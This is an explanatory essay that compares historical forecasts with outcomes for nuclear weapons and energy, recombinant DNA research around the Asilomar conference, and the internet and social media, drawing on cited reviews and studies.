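In June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists on the bomb project at the University of Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, sent the US government a secret report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. Its case depended on the forecast that, unless nations agreed on effective international control, an arms race was "certain to ensue" and would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration.

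Franck and colleagues expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American lead. They reasoned that Russian physicists already understood the basic science in 1940, and that a country covering a fifth of the world's land was bound to have uranium. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after their forecast. American intelligence did much worse with far more information. According to Yusuf's review of sixty years of nuclear predictions, an intelligence report issued five days before the Soviet test still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

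The Franck Report was less accurate about how the arms race would unfold. It estimated that other countries might draw even with the United States in eight to ten years, but the Soviet arsenal took more than twenty. It predicted that the race was likely to lead to war, and that the only effective alternative to an international agreement was to disperse America's industry and the population of its big cities. It expressed doubt that the threat of retaliation would protect anyone, because a surprise attack could destroy so much. Nuclear-armed submarines, which are hard for an attacker to find, later weakened that argument. The government rejected the report's advice to demonstrate the bomb on a desert island, so nobody can tell whether a demonstration would have led to an agreement.

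### Ten nuclear powers, or twenty-five

At a news conference on 21 March 1963, a reporter asked John F. Kennedy whether he still hoped for a ban on nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. Many later writers, including Yusuf, present this conditional warning as a failed prediction.

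By 1975 at most seven countries had nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb, and India, which had tested one. Today nine countries have them. South Africa built a few weapons and dismantled them.

Yusuf's review shows that other forecasters also overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread, without attaching Kennedy's condition. The British writer Leonard Beaton thought in 1966 that there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995. By Yusuf's count, the world would have had at least 19 nuclear powers by 2009 if every country that forecasters placed among the leading suspects had built the bomb. Every state that got the bomb was on the forecasters' lists, but most states on the lists never started a weapons programme. American intelligence analysts also overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. In 1957 they predicted that the Soviet Union would have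 up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four.

Yusuf's main explanation is that forecasters confused the ability to build a bomb with the wish to have one. A secret memorandum from February 1963 by Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, supports this. McNamara named eight countries that might get the bomb within a decade, and four eventually did: China, Israel, India and South Africa. He also rated how much each country wanted it, and the two he rated highest, China and Israel, were the only ones to succeed within the decade.

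### Was the warning wrong, or did it work?

Kennedy's warning may have helped prevent what it predicted, and his government did act on the fear behind it. Four months before the news conference, Bundy (1962), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of State*, recorded that Kennedy had approved talks with the Soviet Union on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. After China's first test in 1964, the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation urged a worldwide treaty, security assurances for India and Japan, and economic penalties for countries that tried to build a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the nuclear powers offered civil technology and promised to pursue disarmament.

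The treaty alone cannot explain the gap between the 25 nuclear powers predicted and the nine that exist. In 1966, two years before the treaty opened for signature, American intelligence dropped every developed country from its list of those most likely to build a bomb. Beaton and a co-author had already described opinion in Canada, India and Japan as hostile to a national bomb in 1962. Pelopidas (2011) argues in *Oracles of Proliferation* that American experts shared a picture of history, which he calls the "proliferation paradigm", that limited how they thought about the future. If nuclear weapons were never bound to spread, the treaty gets credit for stopping countries that would not have built a bomb anyway. The political scientist John Mueller rates the controls a "modest success".

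The better evidence for prevention comes from particular countries. In the 1970s South Korea and Taiwan were both working towards nuclear weapons, and both stopped under heavy American pressure. West Germany and Japan had American protection, which made a bomb of their own less valuable. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped by giving inspectors the right to inspect and by making a secret weapons programme a violation. But states that badly wanted the bomb could avoid the restriction by staying out, as India, Pakistan and Israel did, and North Korea joined and then left.

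Kennedy deserves partial credit by the standard set for warnings, because identifiable steps stopped at least two countries that were trying to build nuclear weapons. But his figures were too high. Even without any treaty, reaching 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 would have required many governments to want nuclear weapons, and they showed little sign of that.

### The war that has not happened

Leaving out weapons, nuclear energy has been preferable to coal unless its harms are given very heavy weight. Nuclear stations generated about 97,000 terawatt-hours between 1965 and 2021. Generating the same amount from coal would have killed about 2.4 million people at the European death rate, and an equal mix of coal and gas would have killed about 1.3 million. Nuclear accidents killed a few thousand people, or some tens of thousands on the highest estimates. Nuclear energy also left abandoned towns,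 very large clean-up bills and waste that needs guarding for millennia.

The effects of nuclear weapons cannot be fully separated from those of civil nuclear power. The United States had bombs twelve years before it had a commercial reactor, and the superpowers would have built their arsenals without nuclear electricity. But India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation had warned in 1965 that civil programmes were giving many nations the knowledge and materials for a bomb.

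Even a small probability of nuclear war can outweigh all the other effects of nuclear energy. Avoiding 2.4 million deaths over 57 years saves about 42,000 lives a year. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, an annual chance of only 1 in 2,400 would cancel that benefit on average. For a war that would kill a billion, 1 in 24,000 would be enough. These thresholds are ten times higher if nuclear energy accounts for only a tenth of the risk, but they are still very low.

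Nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to know whether it cancels the benefit. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945, but there would have been a 5% chance of this even if the annual risk were 3.6%. The record therefore rules out, with reasonable confidence, only annual risks above 3.6%, which is more than 80 times the level at which a war killing 100 million people would cancel the benefit. Heisbourg argues in *How Bad Would the Further Spread of Nuclear Weapons Be* that the long period without use has made past proliferation look more benign than it was.

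Nuclear weapons may also have saved tens of millions of lives, if fear of retaliation prevented a third world war fought with conventional weapons. Mueller thinks the weapons were essentially irrelevant to that peace, because the great powers already had enough reasons to avoid another such war. No experiment can settle which view is right, so the largest item in the sum of harms and benefits could be a large benefit or zero.

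Franck and colleagues wrote in 1945 that flying had so far brought humanity "much more misery than enjoyment or profit". Few people would say that now, after eight decades of civil aviation. Nuclear electricity has compared favourably with the fossil fuels it replaced, but it is still undecided whether nuclear energy as a whole will do more good than harm, and a single nuclear war could make the harm greater.

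## Recombinant DNA

Franck and colleagues wrote their warning when the atomic bomb was almost finished. Thirty years later, biologists who had learned to join DNA from different organisms tried to judge the danger at a much earlier stage, and paused some of their own experiments while they did so. They had the physicists in mind. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called one planned experiment a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

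### Cutting and joining

DNA carries the instructions that cells follow to make proteins. Recombinant DNA combines stretches of DNA from different sources, such as a frog and a bacterium. Biologists make it with enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions. An enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs and leaves a few unpaired units at each cut end. These "sticky" ends pair with any other end that EcoRI has cut, whichever organism the DNA came from, and another enzyme seals the joint.

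Biologists often insert the foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. They put the plasmid into a bacterium, usually E. coli, which can produce billions of descendants overnight, each carrying the gene. If the bacteria can read the gene, they also make the protein it encodes.

In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into E. coli, which lives in the human gut. Pollack called to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. According to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), Berg's student Janet Mertz then found that the enzyme EcoRI made it easy to join DNA, made molecules containing SV40 genes, and destroyed them instead of putting them into bacteria. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California,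 San Francisco (UCSF) got E. coli to copy recombinant plasmids, and with another of Berg's students they did the same with frog DNA. Berg said the new method "made it possible for anybody to do anything" (Distillations, *An Absolute Good?*, 2025).

### The moratorium of 1974

In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine other scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment. These were giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and linking DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They feared that altered E. coli might pass the new genes to other bacteria and spread them among people, animals or plants.

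They did not estimate the probability of any of this and said their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The biologist Sydney Brenner explained that even a small chance worried them because accidents in this field, unlike car accidents, would be "self-replicating and could also be contagious". Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium.

### Ranking the experiments at Asilomar

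About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume the experiments. They agreed to match each experiment's containment to its presumed risk. Physical containment meant equipment and buildings that kept organisms in. Biological containment, which Brenner promoted, meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment.

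| Presumed risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria | No sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals, birds or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the room, weakened bacteria |
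| High | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

The participants also agreed to defer some experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The ranking was based on guesswork. Participants placed mammalian DNA above frog DNA because they suspected it contained hidden viruses that could infect people. James Watson, who had helped discover DNA's structure and signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to drop the moratorium and scoffed that nobody could even measure the risks. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked one panel which of its members had handled germs that could cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little experience. They were experts in joining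 DNA, but forecasting the risks required knowledge of how bacteria survive, spread and cause disease.

On the last morning nearly everyone voted for the organisers' draft, though four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, opposed it. The next day a committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted it as interim rules, and in June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4.

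### Cambridge objects

That summer Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory brought the dispute to Cambridge, Massachusetts. Several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long enjoyed fighting the university, called hearings. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that Vellucci changed the question from how to run experiments to how to protect a city's health. Vellucci asked why anyone would do this work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country, and he worried about what went down the drains.

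The city council halted all recombinant DNA work for three months and appointed a review board of residents, among them a nun and an engineer. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony and recommended letting research continue under the NIH guidelines, with extra restrictions and health monitoring. A 1977 ordinance wrote these recommendations into law and banned P4 work. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the field, but none became law.

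Scientists also forecast that regulation would cripple research. Berg told Congress that it would discourage young people from entering the field. The Cambridge rules did slow some work at first, and Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere until their laboratory was ready. But the forecast proved wrong in the long run. When the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, it preferred Cambridge partly because the city had already settled its dispute over the research, while neighbouring towns might still ban it. By 2024 ninety communities around Boston had such rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. The rules don't fully explain the cluster, since the companies' founders also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT.

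### Testing the fears

Some reassuring evidence was available before the moratorium. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and participants at a 1973 meeting heard that the recipients' cancer rates showed no sign of change. Anderson and a colleague also reported at Asilomar that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of E. coli, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria.

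In 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and dismissed the fear that foreign DNA would turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. A bacterium needs many traits at once to colonise the gut, cause illness and spread, and K-12 had lost several of them during decades in the laboratory. To test the fear about cancer viruses, NIH scientists then put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into K-12 and fed the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected, although polyoma itself infects mice very easily.

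The estimates fell further after biologists unexpectedly found in 1977 that most animal genes contain interruptions, called introns, which a cell must edit out before it can make the protein. Bacteria generally can't do this, so a gene taken straight from an animal's chromosomes is unlikely to produce anything in E. coli, harmful or otherwise.

The NIH began relaxing its guidelines at the end of 1978. Scheffler links the relaxation to the Reagan administration's enthusiasm for deregulation, but Reagan took office in 1981, so this can explain only the later steps. Berg and Singer, two of Asilomar's organisers, reported in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that most recombinant DNA experiments were by then unregulated and that good high schools taught them.

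### Benefits, listed and unlisted

The Asilomar organisers had asked participants to play down the benefits, so the clearest forecasts of benefits come from elsewhere. In 1969 Peter Lobban, a Stanford graduate student, proposed using bacteria to make human hormones. In 1974 the geneticist Joshua Lederberg said that gene cloning might completely change how drug companies made insulin and antibiotics. Others hoped for gene therapies and for crops that would take their own nitrogen from the air.

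Lobban was right about the first big commercial use. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976, its scientists and their partners made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and US regulators approved the drug in 1982. People with diabetes already had insulin from pigs and cattle, so the new drug helped them less than it might seem. Growth hormone brought a clearer benefit. Until 1985 manufacturers extracted it from human corpses, and some batches gave patients a fatal brain disease. The bacterial version, which carries no such risk, went on sale that year.

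A hepatitis B vaccine and clotting factors for haemophilia followed, and farmers began planting insect-resistant and herbicide-tolerant crops widely in the mid-1990s. Other predicted products have taken much longer. US regulators did not approve a gene therapy until 2017, and farmers still cannot buy wheat that makes its own nitrogen fertiliser. Berg and Singer concede that useful products arrived more slowly than scientists had predicted in 1975.

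They also write that very few people at Asilomar foresaw how widely the technology would spread. They found its influence in palaeontology, anthropology, linguistics and, to their surprise, forensic science. Courts have since used DNA evidence to convict criminals and free innocent prisoners. Biologists had feared spreading cancer genes, but by 1995 they had used the new methods to identify about 100 genes whose mutations contribute to cancer.

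Genetically modified crops have a mixed record. Insect-resistant cotton reduced insecticide spraying, while herbicide-tolerant crops encouraged farmers to rely on one weedkiller, glyphosate, until many weeds became resistant to it. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified food, publicised a statement in 2025 that lists both kinds of crop among biotechnology's disasters. That description is hard to reconcile with the fall in insecticide use, but the resistant weeds are a real harm. The Asilomar organisers warned only in general terms that large-scale use of the technology in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems.

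### Overestimated, contained or postponed

Berg and Singer concluded that the scientists who had seen no risk at all were right, because researchers had done "literally millions" of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the fears of "Frankenstein-type microbes" "greatly overstated". But the lack of documented harm could also mean that containment worked.

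Containment may not explain the clean safety record, which continued after the NIH relaxed the rules. Containment also sometimes failed without causing known harm. In 1977 a UCSF researcher racing to clone the insulin gene used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. An observer in Boyer's laboratory reported that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". In 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered E. coli down a sink.

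These lapses are better evidence about physical barriers than about biological ones, because laboratories kept using weakened bacteria. If three million experiments caused no epidemic, the average risk of one per experiment is probably below one in a million. But nearly all of those experiments put ordinary genes into harmless organisms, so the average is weak evidence about the few most dangerous ones.

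In 2001 Australian researchers who had been trying to make mice infertile reported that adding a single gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox that does not infect people, had produced a virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. So an added gene can make a germ much deadlier by accident, as the signers of the 1974 letter had feared. They overestimated the danger of most work that laboratories wanted to do, but the conference was right to hold back experiments with highly dangerous germs. The organisers also deserve credit for writing that many hazards might prove "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect".

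Recombinant DNA has so far done much more good than harm, even counting all resistant weeds as a harm. A single engineered epidemic could change that, and some people think one has already happened. The campaigners' statement calls a laboratory origin for Covid-19 "plausible", while the historian of genetics Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, says that people who blame the pandemic on research into making viruses more dangerous are mistaken. Much of the published scientific evidence points to animals at a market in Wuhan, but some US intelligence agencies favour a laboratory accident, mostly with low confidence. Such an accident would not necessarily have involved an engineered virus.

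### What Asilomar left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by excluding discussion of military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. Berg and Singer later defended leaving out ethical questions, saying that time was short and human applications were too speculative. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but decided against it. Signer's concern had some basis, since in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos with a newer technique.

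Commercial ownership was not on the agenda at Asilomar. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, and Berg knew about it before the conference. Cobb argues that if the application had become public, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich quick. The omission also weakened the forecast. The NIH could impose its guidelines only on institutions it funded, while companies soon accounted for at least 95% of recombinant DNA use. Asilomar's participants treated 10 litres as a large culture, but drug companies grow bacteria in thousands of litres.

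Leaving out deliberate misuse was a more serious error. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb reports that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved. Soviet scientists went on to engineer plague and anthrax bacteria that resisted several antibiotics. This was close to the first type of experiment that the 1974 letter had asked scientists to put off, but weakened bacteria and air locks could not stop a government from making a dangerous germ on purpose. The engineered strains caused no known epidemic, and Imperiale and Casadevall note that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the past 50 years.

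When about 300 people returned to Asilomar in February 2025, the organisers put biological weapons on the programme and invited social scientists, activists and many younger researchers. The participants could not agree on a single position, so they published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only about a tenth of them. They again did not discuss human genetic engineering, and they said little about experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

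They did discuss mirror life, which nobody has yet made. Many of life's molecules exist in only one of two possible mirror-image forms. A bacterium built from the opposite forms might escape immune defences that recognise germs by their shape. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, belongs to a group that has called for a moratorium. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), she distinguishes combining properties of existing organisms, which was the subject in 1975, from building something that does not exist in nature.

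That difference makes the good record of recombinant DNA less reassuring. Berg and Singer explain that worries about moving genes between species faded partly because biologists found that it also happens in nature. There is no such natural precedent for a mirror bacterium. In *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*, Gillum and Daemmrich propose letting low-risk research continue, restricting work on anything that can copy itself, and reassessing the rules at milestones defined in advance.

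## The internet and social media

People published hundreds of forecasts of the internet's effects, whereas the scientists at Asilomar left one short statement of their fears. The internet grew out of a research network that the US government set up in 1969. It reached the general public after 1993, when a team at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a browser that made the World Wide Web easy to use and showed pictures as well as text.

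Ithiel de Sola Pool, who studied the old telephone forecasts, made his own forecast about linked computers before he died in 1984. According to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I*, he expected them to form an open communications system and warned that regulators could delay its benefits.

### Predictions from the press

Book and Frontani applied Pool's method to 244 predictions, most of them published between 1993 and 1995. Their team searched a news database for the internet and its older names, such as "information superhighway", alongside words like "predict" and "forecast". They relied mainly on *The New York Times* and *Wired*, a magazine for enthusiasts, and added *Being Digital*, a 1995 book by Nicholas Negroponte of MIT. They recorded who made each prediction, its field, and which of Pool's four types it belonged to.

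The sample leans towards optimists. *Wired* often hired experts to write about other experts and themselves, while most of the doubters were journalists. Book and Frontani sorted the predictions into nine themes, including commerce, schools, privacy and a smaller, more democratic world. They did not grade the predictions because most were too vague, though they concluded that the successes far outweighed the omissions. A few predictions had numbers and dates and can be checked.

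In 1994 Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet, predicted that it would have 300 million users by the end of the decade. It had about 280 million in 1999 and 400 million in 2000. Nicholas Negroponte guessed a billion by 2000, but the internet didn't reach that number until around 2005.

**Commerce.** Forecasters mentioned shopping more often than any other activity. In 1995 Dave Chalk, an industry expert, expected 5% of retail purchases to be online by 2000. The American share was about 1% that year and reached 5% around 2012. In February 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll, writing in *Newsweek*, mocked Negroponte for saying that people would soon buy books over the internet. Amazon began selling them that July. Several forecasters expected the internet to eliminate middlemen, but the analyst Esther Dyson predicted that much of the money would go to trusted intermediaries who select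 and filter. The success of Amazon and Google suggests that she was right.

**Schools.** The filmmaker George Lucas wanted a telephone line in every classroom, and nearly all American public schools had internet access by the early 2000s. Daniel Max wrote in *The Guardian* that cyberspace would be like a better kind of school, without teachers. Schools still have teachers, and test scores fell when the pandemic moved many lessons online in 2020.

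Book and Frontani found few predictions about privacy, but one was excellent. Stewart Baker, a former lawyer for the National Security Agency, wrote in 1994 that the biggest threats would come "not from what we keep secret, but from what we reveal willingly".

Book and Frontani also noted that hardly any forecasters anticipated the power of companies that sold internet access, the boom in parcel delivery or the importance of advertising. The last omission mattered most because advertising came to pay for search engines and social networks, so these companies earned more when people spent more time looking at a screen.

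### Asking experts about 2020

Between 2005 and 2011, Elon University and the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked experts four times what life would be like in 2020. *The Future of the Internet II* (Anderson and Rainie, 2006) reports that the organisers of the first survey invited 550 internet leaders and sceptics, many of whom had made predictions in the early 1990s, and encouraged them to pass the invitation on. Of the 742 people who answered, more than half had been online before 1993. This was not a random sample, and people who had built careers on the internet may have been unusually hopeful about it.

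The table grades eight scenarios from the first two rounds. The 2007–08 votes come from Elon University's *Experts and analysts assess the future of the internet* (2008) and cover only the 578 experts, not the 618 other participants.

| Scenario for 2020 | Asked in | Agreed | Came true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very cheap mobile service for anyone, anywhere | 2005–06 | 56% | No, though most people had coverage |
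| English so indispensable that it displaces some languages | 2005–06 | 42% | No |
| Virtual worlds make most people more productive and addict many | 2005–06 | 56% | No |
| Global networks completely blur national boundaries | 2005–06 | 52% | No |
| Some people left behind by technology turn to terror | 2005–06 | 58% | No |
| The mobile phone is most people's main connection | 2007–08 | 77% | Yes |
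| The internet makes people much more tolerant | 2007–08 | 32% | No |
| Most well-equipped users spend time in virtual or augmented reality | 2007–08 | 55% | No |

The majority was right about three of the eight scenarios. If the share who agreed is treated as a probability, the average Brier score on the halved scale is 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. This measure is rough, because the share who agreed with a scenario does not show how likely any respondent thought it was. The scenarios were also hard to satisfy because Anderson and Rainie deliberately combined several claims in each one to provoke discussion. Many respondents agreed with only part of what they voted for.

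Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020) reviewed eight trends and judged many of the forecasts "on the mark". That judgement is generous, since the review also found that 93% of the world's people had 3G coverage or better but only 54% used the internet. A gigabyte of data cost $75.20 on average in Zimbabwe and 88 cents in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

The review called the blurring of work and home "indisputably true", and 56% of experts had predicted it. But in the scenario, workers would also give up the boundary willingly and be better off. In 2020 the pandemic forced many of them to work at home, and the review gives no evidence on whether this made them happier.

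Some forecasts still can't be graded. *The Future of the Internet* (Anderson and Rainie, 2010) reports that 81% of 371 longtime experts, and 76% of all 895 respondents, chose the statement that internet use would have "enhanced human intelligence" by 2020. The statement rejected the writer Nicholas Carr's argument that easy searching was weakening his ability to concentrate. Many respondents thought people would lose some skills, such as memorising facts, and gain others, such as evaluating them. No agreed measure of intelligence combines these losses and gains. In the same survey, 80% agreed that the most exciting gadgets and applications of 2020 would often come "out of the blue", so most of the experts did not expect to foresee them all.

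### What the experts said they had missed

For the 2020 review, Elon University interviewed nine of the original experts. Several had correctly disagreed with the majority, so the interviews are more useful for finding gaps in the forecasts than for judging how accurate the whole group was.

Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had argued against Carr in 2009, said he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. He and his colleagues had thought of the internet as a way to find information, but people mostly wanted it for dealing with one another. He had also assumed that helping marginalised groups to find each other was always good, forgetting that society had pushed some groups to the margins because they were harmful. He was pleasantly surprised by how much young people were creating.

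Christine Boese, a digital strategist, predicted in 2008 that the internet would strengthen extremes at the expense of the middle. She was "very confident" in this prediction, but she did not expect online hostility to spread so far into face-to-face life. She partly blamed cable news, which had little to do with the internet. Louis Nauges, a technology strategist, correctly predicted that the mobile internet would dominate, but he was surprised that Nokia and BlackBerry collapsed.

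Carr thought the research of the 2010s had proved him right, and cited experiments in which the mere presence of a phone reduced people's working memory. The psychologists Ruiz Pardo and Minda repeated one of those experiments in 2022 and did not find the effect. His 2008 forecast has held up better. He predicted that by 2020 businesses and governments would monitor and manipulate people on an unimaginable scale, and that most people would happily trade their privacy for convenience and lower prices.

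### Would the internet spread democracy?

People who expected the internet to spread democracy argued that dictators depend on controlling information, and that nobody can easily control a network without a centre. Citizens would therefore learn what their rulers were hiding, talk to people abroad and organise. In 1991 an editorial in the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* predicted that the average American would soon have better information about world events than the president had then, and that this would promote "participatory democracy". The next year Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, suggested that international boundaries might lose their meaning because people in China and Iraq were talking to Americans without their governments' knowledge. In 2000 President Bill Clinton compared China's attempts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall.

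Baker disagreed in 1995. He called the belief that the internet could free closed societies "the wisdom of the day" and predicted that foreign governments would look for ways to control it as soon as they understood it. The Chinese government blocked foreign sites and made domestic companies censor their own users. Later research suggests that blocking was only part of the reason the optimists were wrong. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools to get around the censorship and reported in 2019 that access alone had almost no effect, because few students looked for banned news. Students whom the researchers temporarily encouraged to read foreign news kept reading it afterward and changed their political views.

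Months before the Arab uprisings of 2011, the journalist Malcolm Gladwell argued that social media could not produce serious activism. The uprisings then seemed to prove the optimists right. Protesters brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt, and one Egyptian organiser publicly thanked Facebook. In a conversation with Karpf and Miller published by the Social Science Research Council, Sarah Jackson, who studies communication, says Gladwell's pessimism was wrong. But she says Western commentators then made the opposite mistake by crediting the internet with the revolutions and ignoring decades of dangerous organising, much of it by people who had no internet connection.

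The uprisings did not produce lasting democracies. Egypt's army took power in 2013, and Tunisia's elected president suspended parliament in 2021. Governments' crackdowns on protesters also prompted the 2011 canvassing reported by the Pew Research Center, in which experts chose between two futures for technology companies. Of those canvassed, 51% chose a future in which governments and markets would penalise Western firms that helped autocrats to monitor or block protesters, and 34% chose one in which firms would make their services less useful to dissidents. Neither came fully true, and monitors counted 213 deliberate internet shutdowns in 33 countries in 2019.

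By then the experts had become more pessimistic. In Pew Research Center's *Many Tech Experts Say Digital Disruption Will Hurt Democracy* (2020), 49% expected technology use to weaken democracy by 2030, while 33% expected it to strengthen democracy. David Karpf, a political scientist, notes in the same conversation with Jackson that expectations of technology tend to follow the political mood. The pessimism of 2020 may therefore be no more reliable than the optimism of 1995.

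The original forecast was wrong as a general rule. The share of people using the internet worldwide rose from about 7% in 2000 to roughly three-quarters in 2025, yet the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which rates political systems, found that 72% of the world's people lived under autocracies in 2024. There is better evidence for a narrower version, that the internet made many governments less popular, which helped democrats in some places and their opponents in others. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya compared regions of 116 countries as mobile internet arrived between 2008 and 2017. They found that it lowered people's approval of their government and helped to expose corruption, but only where the state did not censor the internet. In Europe, the parties that gained were mostly populist.

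### Ranked feeds and home-made video

Two of the most popular uses of the internet today are scrolling through ranked feeds and watching videos made by ordinary people. To rank a feed, software estimates how likely the user is to like, share or comment on each post, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds the results. The posts with the highest totals appear first. If a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 15, a post that starts an argument, with a 10% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment, scores 0.7. It appears above a pleasant photograph with a 50% chance of a like and no chance of a comment, which scores 0.5.

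Nobody in the 1993–95 collection described the social media feed. Negroponte and the novelist Michael Crichton came closest, predicting software agents that would read all the news and assemble a personal front page. They were right about personal selection, but they imagined agents working for the reader, whereas companies run feeds to sell advertising, which most forecasters had overlooked. In 1993 Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, warned of "electronic narcotics" that would offer instant gratification and serve large corporations. He anticipated the feed's purpose but not how it would work.

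Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, so the later experts had less excuse for overlooking ranked feeds, but none of the 15 scenarios in the first two canvassings mentions them. Boese said in 2020 that such feeds were not yet a powerful social force when she answered in 2008.

Forecasters did better with home-made video, at least in principle. James Cappio wrote in *Wired* in 1994 that everybody would be able to make any kind of art and send it to anyone on the planet. He wrongly concluded that the need for an entertainment industry would disappear; film studios and streaming companies are still large businesses. Paul Saffo, a professional forecaster, predicted that people with unusual points of view could become "the superstars of cyberspace". But Kapor described video in the home as thousands of movies chosen by remote control. Only one of the 15 later scenarios mentions YouTube, as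 a place where somebody might expose a person's past misconduct.

It's easier to show that people failed to predict the ranked feed than how it affected society. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues gave tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the sites, but their political attitudes barely changed. In 2024, Piccardi and colleagues reordered feeds on X so that people saw more or fewer hostile political posts. After ten days, their feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. Neither experiment could test what happens when a whole country uses ranked feeds for a decade.

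### The dispute over teenagers

In Pew Research Center's *The Future of Online Socializing*, 85% of the 895 respondents in 2010 agreed that by 2020 they would see the internet as mostly a positive force in their own relationships. A few predicted that a lack of meaningful relationships would cause new forms of depression. Social media had been popular for only about five years, and the question did not mention teenagers, who have since become the main focus of the debate over its effects.

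The share of Americans aged 12 to 17 who reported a major depressive episode in the previous year rose from about 8% in 2011 to about 20% in 2021. Smartphones and Instagram spread over the same period. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that they caused much of the increase by taking time away from sleep and friends and encouraging girls to compare themselves with others. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that most of the evidence shows only correlation, and that unhappy teenagers may turn to social media more.

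In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of about 355,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing, a correlation of about 0.06. Wearing glasses had a stronger negative association with wellbeing. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge objected that this figure combined social media with television and games, and girls with boys. They found larger associations among girls who use social media heavily. A small average association can hide a serious effect on a minority, but the larger association doesn't show whether the distress or the heavy use came first.

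Better causal evidence comes from comparing people whose access changed for reasons unrelated to their mood. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived, enough to move a typical student from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile of poor mental health. Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, and their wellbeing improved by a similar amount. These effects are real but modest, and most of the people studied were not adolescents.

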